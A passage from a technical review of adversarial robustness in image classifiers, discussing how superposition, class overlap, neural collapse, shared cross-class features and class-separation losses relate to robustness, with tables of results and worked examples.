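|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlap is the average absolute cosine between two classes' output weights. As predicted, attacks follow the overlap more closely in narrower layers. In one example, an attack that changed a prediction from truck to car also lowered the horse score and raised the ship score. A ResNet-50 and an MLP-Mixer showed the same trend.

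The linear output layer makes some of this agreement automatic. If an attack moves the features along w_B − w_A, class C's score must change in proportion to w_C · (w_B − w_A), whatever made the attack possible. With only two dimensions, all ten class scores also depend on the same two feature values. The correlations show that class overlap affects how an attack changes the other classes' scores, but they don't show that overlap lets the attack succeed.

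The accuracies don't support that second claim for this network. Going from two to ten dimensions cut the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12, which is close to 1/9, the overlap in a simplex arrangement of ten classes. Yet accuracy under PGD rose by only 2.3 points. Of the images that the network classified correctly without an attack, about 20% were still classified correctly under attack with two dimensions and 15% with ten. A network can therefore remain highly vulnerable even when the classes are almost as far apart as possible in its output weights.

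Stevinson and colleagues instead take these accuracies as evidence that adversarial vulnerability is not just a symptom of low capacity. As the layer got wider, accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, in step with clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack hardly moved. Their reading is fair, but the same figures are also evidence against class overlap as the main cause here. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and say that other weaknesses may dominate elsewhere.

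The third prediction held for networks trained from scratch. The overlaps in different CIFAR-10 networks had a correlation of 0.99 with two dimensions and 0.80 with ten. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, tended to be close together. The shared pattern disappeared when Stevinson and colleagues started from a network pretrained on millions of other images. Its accuracy was close to 100%, and its classes were about equally far apart, in a random order. They suggest that the pattern reflects which classes a network confuses, so training would not favor any particular arrangement in a network that confuses almost none.

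A network without a narrow layer can also fit its classes into few dimensions. Strengthening weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, reduced the number of dimensions that the transformer mainly used from 29 to 6, while the correlation between attacks and class overlap rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues warn that this common technique may create vulnerabilities, but they report no robust accuracies for these networks, and the correlation alone doesn't measure robustness.

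### Counting effective features

None of those image classifiers was trained adversarially, so we can't learn from them how adversarial training changes the features. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained many networks with and without it and estimated how many features each one used. Like Gorton and Lewis, they trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' activations, but used a different measure.

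They add up how strongly each autoencoder feature is active over many inputs and divide by the total for all features. This gives each feature a share p_i. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−Σ p_i · ln p_i)

They measure superposition as F/N, where N is the number of neurons in the layer. Suppose that a layer has four neurons and the autoencoder finds eight features:

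| Shares of the total activity | F | F/N |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% for each feature | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 50% for one, 7.1% for each of the others | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| 93% for one, 1% for each of the others | 1.5 | 0.4 |

A feature that is rarely or weakly active therefore adds little to F. The formula doesn't use the features' directions. In the last row, F/N is far below 1, which would indicate no superposition, even though eight directions in four dimensions must overlap.

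Bereska and colleagues checked the measure on 100 toy models with 20 features and five dimensions. The values they got through autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with values calculated from the models' weights. The absolute count depends on the autoencoder's settings, and with a weak sparsity penalty it kept growing as the dictionary grew. They therefore recommend comparing networks measured with the same settings rather than interpreting a single count.

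### When adversarial training adds features

Elhage and colleagues' account predicts that adversarial training should always reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction against the hypotheses that harder tasks push the effect of adversarial training towards fewer features and that greater network capacity pushes it towards more.

The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two to ten classes. The smallest networks had one hidden layer of 8 to 512 units or 8 to 64 filters, and the largest were ResNet-18s with a quarter to twice the normal width. For each condition, networks were trained with several perturbation budgets (ε), and a straight line was fitted to the feature count, divided by its value without adversarial training, as a function of ε. A slope of 1 means raising ε by 0.1 adds 10% of the original count.

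Adversarial training increased the number of effective features in two-class tasks, up to twice the original count, contrary to the prediction of a universal reduction. In ten-class tasks, it often reduced the number, by up to 60%, especially in early layers. The feature count, as a fraction of the original, had a lower slope against ε in tasks with more classes. On a scale that ranks two, three, five and ten classes from 1 to 4, each step lowered this slope by 0.745 (p < 0.001). At ε = 0.3, the difference between two and ten classes is about 67% of the original count.

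Fashion-MNIST, the harder of the two grayscale datasets, also had lower slopes than MNIST. This result is less certain because its p-value is 0.047 and the standard error in the paper doesn't match the test statistic.

Capacity had the opposite effect. Among networks with one hidden layer, those with 8 units or filters lost features on every task, while those with 512 units or 64 filters gained features, even with ten classes. The slope rose by 0.220 for each unit of log width (p < 0.001).

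In ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, the slope rose by 31.0 for each unit of log width (p = 0.004), an estimate based on four widths. At double width, the slope was close to 80. The paper doesn't state the CIFAR-10 budgets. With ε = 0.3, a slope of 80 would mean 25 times the original number of features, but the largest increase in any layer was about fourfold. A budget of 8/255 would fit better, since it gives about 3.5 times the original number. The trend with width is more informative than the size of these slopes.

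In the normal-width ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the later layers gained features, some reaching four times their original number. At a quarter of the width, the late layers no longer gained features and the early layers had smaller losses. By this measure, a normal-width ResNet-18 has room for extra features in its late layers on CIFAR-10. Any shortage of capacity is more likely to be in the early layers, although losing features there could also be a useful defence against tiny changes in colour.

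Bereska and colleagues describe two regimes, in which a network with plenty of capacity for its task adds features that help defend it, while one with too little capacity drops features. This would fit the smaller loss of clean accuracy in wide networks. However, they did not test whether gaining or losing features caused robustness to change.

Bereska and colleagues have no explanation for several irregularities in their results. In three-class tasks, a budget of 0.1 often increased the feature count, while a budget of 0.3 reduced it below its original level. Some two-class networks had fewer features than three-class ones, contrary to the effect of task difficulty. The count on attacked images was sometimes close to the count on clean images and sometimes far from it. The feature count fell most in the first layer of networks without convolutions, but in the second layer of convolutional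 ones. The results were statistically stronger for convolutional networks, with p-values below 0.02 compared with about 0.09 for the others.

### Why the measurements disagree

The studies with adversarial training seem to conflict, most obviously on ResNet-18s:

| Study | Networks | Measure | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Lewis | Toy models | Squared weights per dimension | Lower |
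| *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* | Toy models | Number of features with a direction longer than 0.01 | Lower |
| Gorton and Lewis | ResNet-18s on ImageNet | Autoencoder error | Lower |
| Bereska and colleagues | Small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Effective features | Lower or higher, depending on task and width |
| Bereska and colleagues | ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 | Effective features | Lower in early layers, higher in late ones at normal width |

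Different tasks could explain much of this. The usual version of ImageNet has a thousand classes, whose centres would need 999 dimensions to form a simplex, but a ResNet-18's last layer has only 512. The toy models must fit 100 features into 20 dimensions. In both cases the network has too few dimensions, and Bereska and colleagues' account predicts that it will lose features. CIFAR-10, by contrast, needs only nine dimensions for its class centres.

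The two autoencoder measures can also give conflicting results on the same networks. For example, one network might activate the same 50 features for every image, in varying amounts, while another activates only 5 of its 200 features for each image. If the activity is evenly shared overall, F is 50 for the first network and 200 for the second. But an autoencoder that can use only eight features at a time will reconstruct the second network's activations with much less error. The second network would therefore have less superposition than the first by Gorton and Lewis's measure and more by Bereska and colleagues' measure. Measuring both F and the autoencoder error on the same networks would show how much of the conflict between the studies comes from their measures, but neither study did this.

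Neither quantity measures overlap directly. Shi and colleagues count features as being in superposition only if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a specified kind can read each feature back accurately enough. Sparse autoencoders also may not find a network's true features. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

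The toy models avoid these problems because their features are known, but their robust versions have less superposition partly because they store less information. An experiment could separate the two effects by reducing the overlap between features in a trained classifier without changing its capacity, then checking whether robustness improved and clean accuracy did not fall. None of these studies has shown such an improvement. Gorton and Lewis had no way to control superposition in a real network.

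Stevinson and colleagues widened the narrow layer of their transformer from two to ten dimensions, which added only about 3,000 weights to a network of roughly 30 million. This improved clean accuracy and reduced class overlap, but accuracy under attack stayed below 14%. However, the change affected only the overlap between classes in the last layer, and features in earlier layers may have overlapped as much as before. Bereska and colleagues propose changing the architecture, for example with an activation function designed to limit superposition, and then measuring robustness.

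## Class overlap measured in adversarially trained networks

Plots of test images in adversarially trained networks show classes overlapping, but such a network can separate its training images almost perfectly. These networks also seem to be most robust at the stage of training when related classes share the most evidence, so some overlap may be useful.

### Plots of mixed classes

Li and colleagues based their diagnosis on plots of the last-layer features of several ResNet-18s. They trained one network on clean CIFAR-10 images and others with robust methods, including PGD training and TRADES. They plotted clean test images together with copies attacked with 20 steps of PGD. The plots use t-SNE, a method that maps points from many dimensions to two so that close neighbours stay close.

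In the ordinarily trained network, clean images formed a separate cluster for each class, and attacked images landed far from the clean ones. In the adversarially trained networks, the classes overlapped more for both clean and attacked images. Li and colleagues concluded that the features were too spread out within each class and too similar between classes. They suggested that this could explain both the low clean accuracy of robust networks and the large gap between their training and test accuracy.

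t-SNE plots are weak evidence for this. The method picks a separate distance scale for each point, so that every point has roughly the same number of effective neighbours. This enlarges dense clusters and shrinks loose ones, so the size of a cluster on the page tells us little about its spread in the network. The distances between clusters are also unreliable, and the picture changes with the settings. A plot can show that classes mix, but it can't measure how much.

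Some of the mixing also follows directly from the networks' accuracy. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 of Li and colleagues correctly classifies 84.27% of clean test images and 49.44% under the 20-step attack. Every misclassified image lies on the wrong side of a flat boundary in feature space, so with about half of the attacked images misclassified, a plot is likely to look mixed whatever the cause of the errors.

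Li and colleagues also averaged the feature similarity for each pair of classes and plotted the results as a heat map without printed values. The heat map compares ordinary adversarial training with their own method and doesn't include non-adversarial training. The claim that classes are more alike after adversarial training than after non-adversarial training therefore rests on the t-SNE plots.

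### Near-perfect separation on training images

In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) directly tracked the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, the angles between class centres, and the lengths of the centres. Neural collapse is the simplex pattern that Papyan and colleagues found in the arrangement of classes in ordinary networks. Su and colleagues trained ResNet-18s and VGG networks (an older convolutional design) for 400 passes through the data, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

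The ordinary networks reached the simplex on clean training images. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly disturbed it, but PGD with the same budget destroyed it. Most of the attacked images jumped close to the direction of another class's centre rather than scattering at random, although the attack only aimed to raise the loss on the correct class.

Well-separated features don't make a network robust. In a ten-class simplex, the distance between two class centres is about 1.5 times the distance from each centre to the middle. Changing an image's colour values by 8/255 moved its features most of the way across that gap. The separation didn't prevent this because the feature extractor's Lipschitz constant was so large.

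Adversarial training with PGD also arranged the class centres in a simplex. The networks reached 100% accuracy on both clean and attacked training images, and the class centres of the two sets had the same arrangement. Attacked images remained more spread out around their centres than clean ones. A classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class centre was also robust to the attacks on these training images.

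This result also indicates that a ResNet-18 has enough capacity to fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly, at least against the attack used in training, while keeping the ten classes almost ideally separated. The theoretical bounds on network size had not settled whether a network of this size could do this.

The separation broke down on attacked test images, which no longer formed a simplex, and the networks classified fewer than 40% of them correctly. Ordinary networks also lose some of this arrangement on test images, but Su and colleagues found that robustly trained networks lose more. The plots of Li and colleagues show test images, so the mixing in them is compatible with near-perfect separation during training. Neither a shortage of dimensions nor the attack itself explains why the separation fails to carry over to new images.

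### Robustness without a simplex

The networks that Su and colleagues trained with TRADES also fitted the training data, and both terms of the TRADES loss fell towards zero, but the networks' class centres never approached a simplex. By the measures of collapse, these networks were about ten times further from the ideal than the PGD-trained networks, on both clean and attacked images.

TRADES networks are no less robust for lacking a simplex. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, a TRADES-trained ResNet-18 had 47.95% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.30% for a PGD-trained one, although the TRADES network was 2.6 points less accurate on clean images. Those networks trained for far fewer steps than the ones in the collapse experiments, so the two sets of results aren't exactly comparable. Still, Su and colleagues are right to conclude that a simplex is unnecessary for robustness.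 They don't explain why the two training methods differ.

Late in PGD training, robust accuracy on test images rose somewhat while the angles between the class centres moved further from the simplex. This also hints that greater separation was not driving robustness, since the angles should otherwise have moved closer to the simplex as robust accuracy rose.

Su and colleagues also computed class centres from the features of each layer and classified images by the nearest centre. In ordinary networks, the early layers classified around 40% of attacked images correctly this way, although the complete network got all of them wrong. The 40% isn't a robust accuracy in the usual sense, because the attack targeted the final output and an attack on the early-layer classifier would probably do much better. The result does show that the attack's effect builds up through the network, since clean and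 attacked images have almost the same features in the first layers but end up in different classes in the last.

### Evidence that several classes share

Features can overlap because the classes have something in common. Cars and trucks, for example, both have wheels, which help distinguish either of them from a frog. Wei, Guo and Wang argue in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* that such cross-class features are useful for robustness and that adversarial training eventually discards them.

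To measure them, they split each class score into the contributions of individual features. If g(x) is the list of features for image x and W[i, j] is the output weight from feature j to class i, the attribution vector for class i is

A_i(x) = (g(x)₁ · W[i, 1], …, g(x)_n · W[i, n])

Its entries add up to the score for class i, apart from any constant. They average this vector over the attacked test images of class i and compute the cosine C[i, j] between the averages for every two classes. The class attribution similarity score is then

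CAS = Σ max(C[i, j], 0), summed over all i ≠ j

For ten classes, the sum has 90 terms, so its maximum is 90. A score of 9 means an average similarity of 0.1.

A small example illustrates the difference between this score and the similarity of the features themselves. Suppose a network has one feature for car roofs, one for cargo beds and one for wheels. Cars have the average features (1, 0, 2) and trucks (0, 1, 2), so the cosine between them is 0.8. The attribution vectors depend on the output weights as well:

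| | Wheels unused | Wheels used |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights for car | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 1) |
| Output weights for truck | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 1) |
| Feature similarity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Attribution vector for car | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 2) |
| Attribution vector for truck | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 2) |
| Attribution similarity | 0.00 | 0.31 |

In the second column, wheels raise the scores for car and truck by 2 each. This makes it harder for an attacker to get a car classified as a frog, but does not affect the choice between car and truck.

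A weakness of attribution similarity is that it can change when predictions don't, because predictions depend only on differences between class scores. Lowering the wheel weight by 1 for every class, including frogs, would leave all predictions unchanged but reduce the similarity from 0.31 to 0. Weight decay, which Wei and colleagues used throughout training, limits this ambiguity in practice because it favors the smallest weights that give the same predictions.

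### How shared evidence changes during training

Adversarially trained networks usually suffer from robust overfitting, meaning that their robust accuracy on test images peaks and then declines while their robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Wei and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training images), and at the usual budget it peaked at epoch 108. They compared the score early in training, at the peak and at the end, for three training budgets:

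| Budget | | Epoch 10 | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Similarity score | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| | Robust accuracy | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | Similarity score | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| | Robust accuracy | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | Similarity score | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 |
| | Robust accuracy | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

At 8/255, the average similarity between two classes rises during training from about 0.19 to 0.28 and then falls to 0.10. Wei and colleagues attribute the rise to the network learning both shared and class-specific features, since both reduce the training loss at first. Once the loss is low, they argue, shared features keep it from falling further, because wheels on a car also raise the score for truck, while the label gives truck a probability of 0%. The network can lower its loss further by relying on class-specific features and memorising training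 images, but this makes it less robust on new ones.

The results at larger perturbation budgets fit this account. Networks trained against stronger attacks learned fewer shared features, so they had fewer to lose, and their robust accuracy fell less after its peak (3.2 points at 16/255, compared with 5.3 at 8/255). Very weak attacks also cause little overfitting, and at 2/255 the best and last networks barely differed in their shared evidence.

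Wei and colleagues found the same fall from the best to the last network on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with a Euclidean budget, and in a small vision transformer. They also trained networks with a one-step attack, which takes less computation but can suddenly make a network lose all its robustness. When that happened, the score dropped to 2.1.

Computing the score by matching each image with the most similar image of the other class gave the same trend. Averaging over all pairs of individual images did not show it, because the similarities stayed near zero throughout training. The shared evidence is therefore clear between class averages or selected images, but barely detectable between a typical car and a typical truck.

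Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a score, offer some illustration. Wei and colleagues chose attacked images that the best network classified correctly and the last one misclassified. For one car, the best network used most of it, including the wheels, while the last one focused on the roof. The last network also relied on a horse's mane and a deer's antlers. These are selected examples, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that many features have no such clear meaning.

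Ordinary training gave much lower scores than adversarial training, with little change late in training. Wei and colleagues used clean images for the ordinary networks and attacked images for the robust ones, so part of the difference could come from the images.

### A model with three classes

Wei and colleagues support their account with a model simple enough to solve exactly. There are three classes, A, B and C. Each has one feature of its own (a, b and c), and each pair of classes shares one (ab, ac and bc). For an input of class A, the features a, ab and ac are Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the other three are zero. The classifier gives weight w₁ to a class's own feature and w₂ to each of its shared features, so the score for A is

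w₁ · a + w₂ · (ab + ac)

The attacker can change every feature by up to ε, which is less than μ/2. The best attack on class A lowers a, ab and ac by ε and raises b, c and bc by ε. After the attack, the leads of A are

over B: w₁(a − 2ε) + w₂(ac − 2ε)

over C: w₁(a − 2ε) + w₂(ab − 2ε)

The feature ab has disappeared from the first line because it counts equally for A and B.

Training tries to make the smaller of the two leads as large as possible on average, with a penalty of (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) on the weights. The smaller lead contains the smaller of ab and ac. For two independent Gaussian values, the smaller one has an average of μ − σ/√π, so the average of the smaller lead is

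w₁(μ − 2ε) + w₂(μ − σ/√π − 2ε)

Balancing this against the penalty gives

w₁ = (μ − 2ε)/λ

w₂ = (μ − σ/√π − 2ε)/λ, or zero if this is negative

Training therefore always gives some weight to a class's own feature, but it gives weight to shared features only while 2ε is below μ − σ/√π. As the attack gets stronger, training drops the shared features first, even though all the features are equally strong. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the limit is ε ≈ 0.359.

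Wei and colleagues also proved that raising w₂ from zero to w₁ always increases the chance that A beats a given rival under attack. At ε = 0.4, where training sets w₂ to zero, A's lead over B has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 (in units of w₁), so it is positive 66% of the time. Setting w₂ equal to w₁ doubles the mean to 0.4 but raises the standard deviation only to 0.71. This increases the chance to 71%, so the features that training discarded were apparently useful.

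But a correct classification requires A to beat both rivals at once, and for that the picture changes:

| | Without shared features | Shared features at full weight |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.2, chance of beating B | 88% | 96% |
| ε = 0.2, chance of beating B and C | 88% | 92% |
| ε = 0.4, chance of beating B | 66% | 71% |
| ε = 0.4, chance of beating B and C | 66% | 57% |

Without shared features, A's leads over B and C are identical, so A beats both or neither. Shared features make the leads differ, which gives the attacker two chances to succeed. The extra evidence outweighs this disadvantage at ε = 0.2 but not at ε = 0.4, where robust accuracy falls by eight points.

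If w₂, the weight on the shared features, rises slightly from zero, the chance of beating both rivals changes in proportion to the average of the smaller shared contribution, which is μ − σ/√π − 2ε. In this model, training drops the shared features exactly when this average is negative, which is when a little weight on them would reduce robust accuracy.

The model also has no training set, because it minimises the average loss over the whole distribution. It therefore can't have a gap between training and test accuracy, so robust overfitting can't occur. The model gives a good reason why strong attacks make shared features less useful, but it doesn't show that losing those features causes the overfitting seen in real networks.

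### Softer labels

If the problem is a label that assigns 100% probability to "car", a label that gives other classes some probability should help preserve shared features. Distillation supplies such labels by using another network's outputs. Wei and colleagues found that with distillation, the best and last checkpoints had similar scores, and robust accuracy fell much less after its peak.

Their third theorem covers a simplified version of soft labels in the three-class model. The loss gets a weight of 1 − β, and a new term with weight β rewards the network for giving some score to the wrong classes. Shared features now survive as long as

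2ε < μ/(1 − β) − σ/√π

This limit is higher than before, and shared features also get more weight at every budget below it. With β = 0.1 and the values used above, the limit for ε rises from 0.359 to 0.415. At ε = 0.4, training therefore keeps the shared features, giving them about an eighth of the weight of a class's own feature.

This follows almost directly from the new term, because shared features raise the scores of the wrong classes. The theorem shows that soft labels preserve these features, but not whether this helps the classifier. In the example, the chance that the correct class outscores one wrong class rises by nearly two percentage points, but the chance that it outscores both falls by just under one. Any benefit of soft labels in real networks must come from something the model leaves out, such as less memorisation of a limited training set.

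### Do the two findings conflict?

Li and colleagues regard similarity between classes as a fault of adversarial training, while Wei and colleagues find the most similarity in the most robust networks. Their measurements don't contradict each other, because Li and colleagues measured the similarity of features, and Wei and colleagues measured the similarity of the evidence that the output layer takes from those features. The similarity of the evidence can change while the similarity of the features stays the same.

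Li and colleagues compared ordinary networks with robust ones, stopping training at the best result on a validation set, while Wei and colleagues followed robust networks over time. Wei and colleagues' overlap scores peak at about the point where Li and colleagues would have stopped, and are lower in ordinary networks. Both studies could therefore be describing the same networks, in which classes look alike and share evidence, though the two groups disagree about whether this is harmful.

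The course of training can't settle that disagreement, because many things change at once. Wei and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth at epoch 100, just before the peak, and memorisation increases afterwards. Their table also shows that a high score isn't enough for robustness. At every budget, the network at epoch 10 scores much higher than the final one but is four to six points less robust.

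The collapse experiments complicate the case for increasing class separation. Su and colleagues trained for twice as many epochs as Wei and colleagues, and their PGD-trained networks moved towards a simplex as the robust training loss approached zero. Robust overfitting begins during the same period, so greater separation on training images can evidently coincide with lower robustness on test images. A useful remedy would have to separate the classes on new images, which is harder to achieve with a loss computed only on the training set.

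A better test would deliberately change the similarity between classes at a fixed stage of training and measure robust accuracy. One group has done something close to this by making related classes more similar.

### Robust networks group related classes

Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, found that adversarial training groups classes into families. They removed everything nonlinear from trained networks, including the activation functions, which left a linear function. For CIFAR-10, this function has 3,072 weights for each class, one per colour value in the image. The cosine between two classes' weights measures how similarly the linear function treats them.

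In robust networks, the cosines were close to 1 between any two animals and between any two vehicles, and close to −1 between an animal and a vehicle. Ordinary networks did not show this grouping as clearly. Bai and colleagues found similar patterns on other datasets with natural groups of classes.

Cosines so close to 1 and −1 mean that all ten lists lie almost along a single line. The stripped network therefore distinguishes animals from vehicles and little else, so it is a poor stand-in for the real network, which also distinguishes cats from dogs. Bai and colleagues also trained a classifier that was linear from the start. The blocks appeared there too, although its clean accuracy was only 29.21% after adversarial training. Finally, they measured distances between the class centres in the features of the complete ResNet-18s, and related classes were again closer together in the robust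 networks.

The grouping could help with unfamiliar classes. Bai and colleagues trained networks on some members of four broad categories, then tested whether they could assign other members to the right category. An ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 90.93% on the familiar classes to 80.75% on the new ones. A robust ResNet-18, trained with a small perturbation budget of 2/255, was less accurate on the familiar classes (87.94%) but more accurate on the new ones (82.50%).

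They then strengthened the grouping during adversarial training, using a penalty on differences between the scores of classes in the same family. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network, no penalty | 84.20% | 50.12% | 46.58% |
| Best network, with penalty | 85.43% | 52.54% | 47.21% |
| Last network, no penalty | 84.27% | 46.50% | 41.90% |
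| Last network, with penalty | 85.53% | 47.78% | 43.21% |

The best networks gain 2.4 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack, which is small enough to be chance. The last networks gain 1.3 points. The penalty also raised the clean accuracy of ordinary training from 92.75% to 93.54%. So Bai and colleagues pulled the scores of related classes together without visibly reducing accuracy or robustness. This counts against the idea that all similarity between classes is harmful. But the penalty acts on the scores rather than the features, and cats and dogs can have similar scores while their features remain easy to separate.

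### Which classes lose the most

The same families appear in the errors that attacks cause. Bai and colleagues recorded the class that a robust ResNet-18 predicted for each attacked image. PGD often changed the prediction from one animal to another, but almost never from a vehicle to an animal. The remaining vulnerability in robust networks is therefore mostly between related classes, such as cats and dogs.

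Classes with a close relative should therefore lose the most under attack. Suppose a single feature separates three classes, with averages of 0 for cats, 2 for dogs and 8 for trucks, and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The boundaries lie halfway between neighbours, at 1 and 5, and an attacker can shift the feature by 1:

| | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 16% | 50% |
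| Dogs | 16% | 52% |
| Trucks | 0.1% | 2.3% |

The attack adds 34 points to the error for cats and about 2 points for trucks, although it is equally strong for both and the classifier applies the same rule to every class. Some difference in error between classes is therefore unavoidable when some classes are closer together than others. Moving the boundary towards 0 would protect dogs but increase the error for cats.

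*To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports, with theoretical and experimental support, that both clean and robust accuracy differ seriously between classes in adversarially trained networks. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) links the differences in robustness to two imbalances, one among the classes that attacks start from and one among the classes they lead to. Its training method tries to reduce both imbalances, and it made robustness more equal between classes. This fits the example, where the outcome for cats depends as much on how near dogs are as on cats themselves.

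On ImageNet, Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, measured the error for each class before and after fine-tuning a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. The budget was 0.03, close to 8/255, and the attack was PGD with 40 steps. The spread is the standard deviation of the error across classes, in percentage points:

| | Clean error | Spread | Error under PGD | Spread |
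|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.87% | 15.65 | 94.06% | 4.71 |
| Adversarial training | 32.17% | 17.78 | 70.32% | 15.77 |
| Adversarial training with extra labels | 26.69% | 16.76 | 32.70% | 15.33 |

Under attack, the ordinary network misclassifies nearly everything, so its accuracy is almost equally low in every class. Adversarial training protects some classes much more than others, which more than triples the spread in accuracy between classes. The gap can therefore widen even if the worst classes stay the same, because the rest become more robust.

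The network in the third row learned to label the attack as well as the usual classes. This more than halved the error under PGD but hardly changed the spread. Such a large gain in robustness is doubtful without a test under AutoAttack, because the extra outputs may make the gradients less useful to PGD.

Most of the increase in spread on clean images, from 15.65 to 17.78 points, may come from the higher average error, so it is not clear evidence that adversarial training harms some classes more than others. The largest possible spread depends on the average error and occurs when a network gets some classes entirely right and the others entirely wrong. It is 40.6 points for an average error of 20.87% and 46.7 points for 32.17%. The measured spread is between 38% and 39% of this maximum in both cases. With the corrected ImageNet labels that Amerehi and Healy also used, that share rises slightly,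 from 32% to 34%.

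## Training losses that push classes apart

If poorly separated features cause the trade-off, a training loss that separates the classes should reduce it. Several groups have built such losses since 2019, and the losses do move the classes apart. They have often raised robust accuracy when combined with adversarial training, though sometimes by much less under AutoAttack than under PGD. Two losses that separate the classes using clean images alone gave little or no protection against strong attacks.

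### Pulling images towards class centres

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, blamed adversarial vulnerability mainly on classes lying too close together in feature space. Their prototype conformity loss gives each class a learned centre, or prototype. For an image with features f and correct class y, the loss is

‖f − w_y‖ − (1/(K − 1)) · Σ over j ≠ y of ( ‖f − w_j‖ + ‖w_y − w_j‖ )

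where w_j is the centre of class j and K is the number of classes. The first term pulls the image towards its own centre. The other two push it away from the other centres and push the centres away from each other. Mustafa and colleagues added this to the usual cross-entropy loss and applied it at several depths of a 110-layer residual network.

They argued that an attack can move an image's features only within a limited region, so it must fail if the regions of different classes never overlap. To prevent overlap, the distance between classes has to be more than twice the distance an attack can move the features. The loss increases the distance between classes but doesn't limit how far an attack can move the features.

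A network can therefore lower this loss just by enlarging its features, which doesn't make it more robust. Suppose two classes have centres at 0 and 4 on a line, and an image of the first class is at 1. Its loss is 1 − (3 + 4) = −6. Doubling all the features and centres lowers the loss to −12.

The paper's main results are 46.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 36.1% on CIFAR-100, under PGD with a budget of 0.03. These figures don't separate the effect of the loss from that of any adversarial training used with it.

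Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, fixed the class centres in advance. They objected to cross-entropy because it depends only on the differences between class scores. If the correct class scores m higher than the next-highest class, the loss is roughly log(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.0067 for m = 5 and 0.00005 for m = 10. Training can therefore always lower the loss a little by pushing the features further out. They proved that, for a family of related losses, this can spread the features more and more thinly.

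They wanted dense clusters instead, because earlier theory had shown that robust learning can need many more training examples than ordinary learning. Packing the examples closely in feature space might make better use of the ones available. Their Max-Mahalanobis center loss penalises the squared distance

‖h(x) − μ_y‖²

between an image's features and a centre μ_y that never moves. The centres are as far apart as possible, which for ten classes means a simplex, and one setting controls their distance from the middle.

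Fixing the centres prevents a network from lowering the loss by enlarging its features, because they would overshoot their targets. It also prevents the network from moving every feature and centre to zero, which would minimise the loss if the centres could move. But the loss still doesn't restrict the feature extractor's Lipschitz constant, which is why a simplex gave Su and colleagues' ordinary networks no protection against PGD.

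Pang and colleagues reported that their loss gave much better robustness than cross-entropy, with similar clean accuracy and without the extra computation of adversarial training. They also found that combining the loss with adversarial training improved robustness to attacks other than the one used in training.

### Why the early results need caution

Large distances between classes can trigger the rounding problem that makes PGD fail with the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a network scores each class by minus the squared distance to its centre, and ten centres form a simplex at a distance of 10 from the middle. For an image at its own class's centre, the correct class scores 222 higher than every other class. The network then gives each wrong class a probability below 10⁻⁹⁶, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so PGD gets no gradient, even if the network would be easy to fool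 in another way.

Pang and colleagues knew of this type of problem. They adapted their attacks to their loss and also used an attack that needs no gradients. But developers often miss the attack that breaks their own defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that this kind of test cannot be automated.

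AutoAttack is automated, so withstanding it is weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding a determined attempt to break a particular defence. Even so, it lowered the reported robustness of nearly every model that Croce and Hein tested, so a PGD result from 2019 is best read as an upper limit on a network's robust accuracy.

### Linking clean and attacked images

Li and colleagues designed adversarial training with feature separability (ATFS) to correct the mixed features they had seen in adversarially trained networks. Unlike the two earlier losses, ATFS compares images directly with one another and has no class centres.

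The method starts with a graph that contains every training image and its attacked copy. Each pair of images has one of three links:

- A clean image and its own attacked copy have a positive link with weight η₁.
- Any other two images of the same class, clean or attacked, have a positive link with weight η₂.
- Two images of different classes have a negative link.

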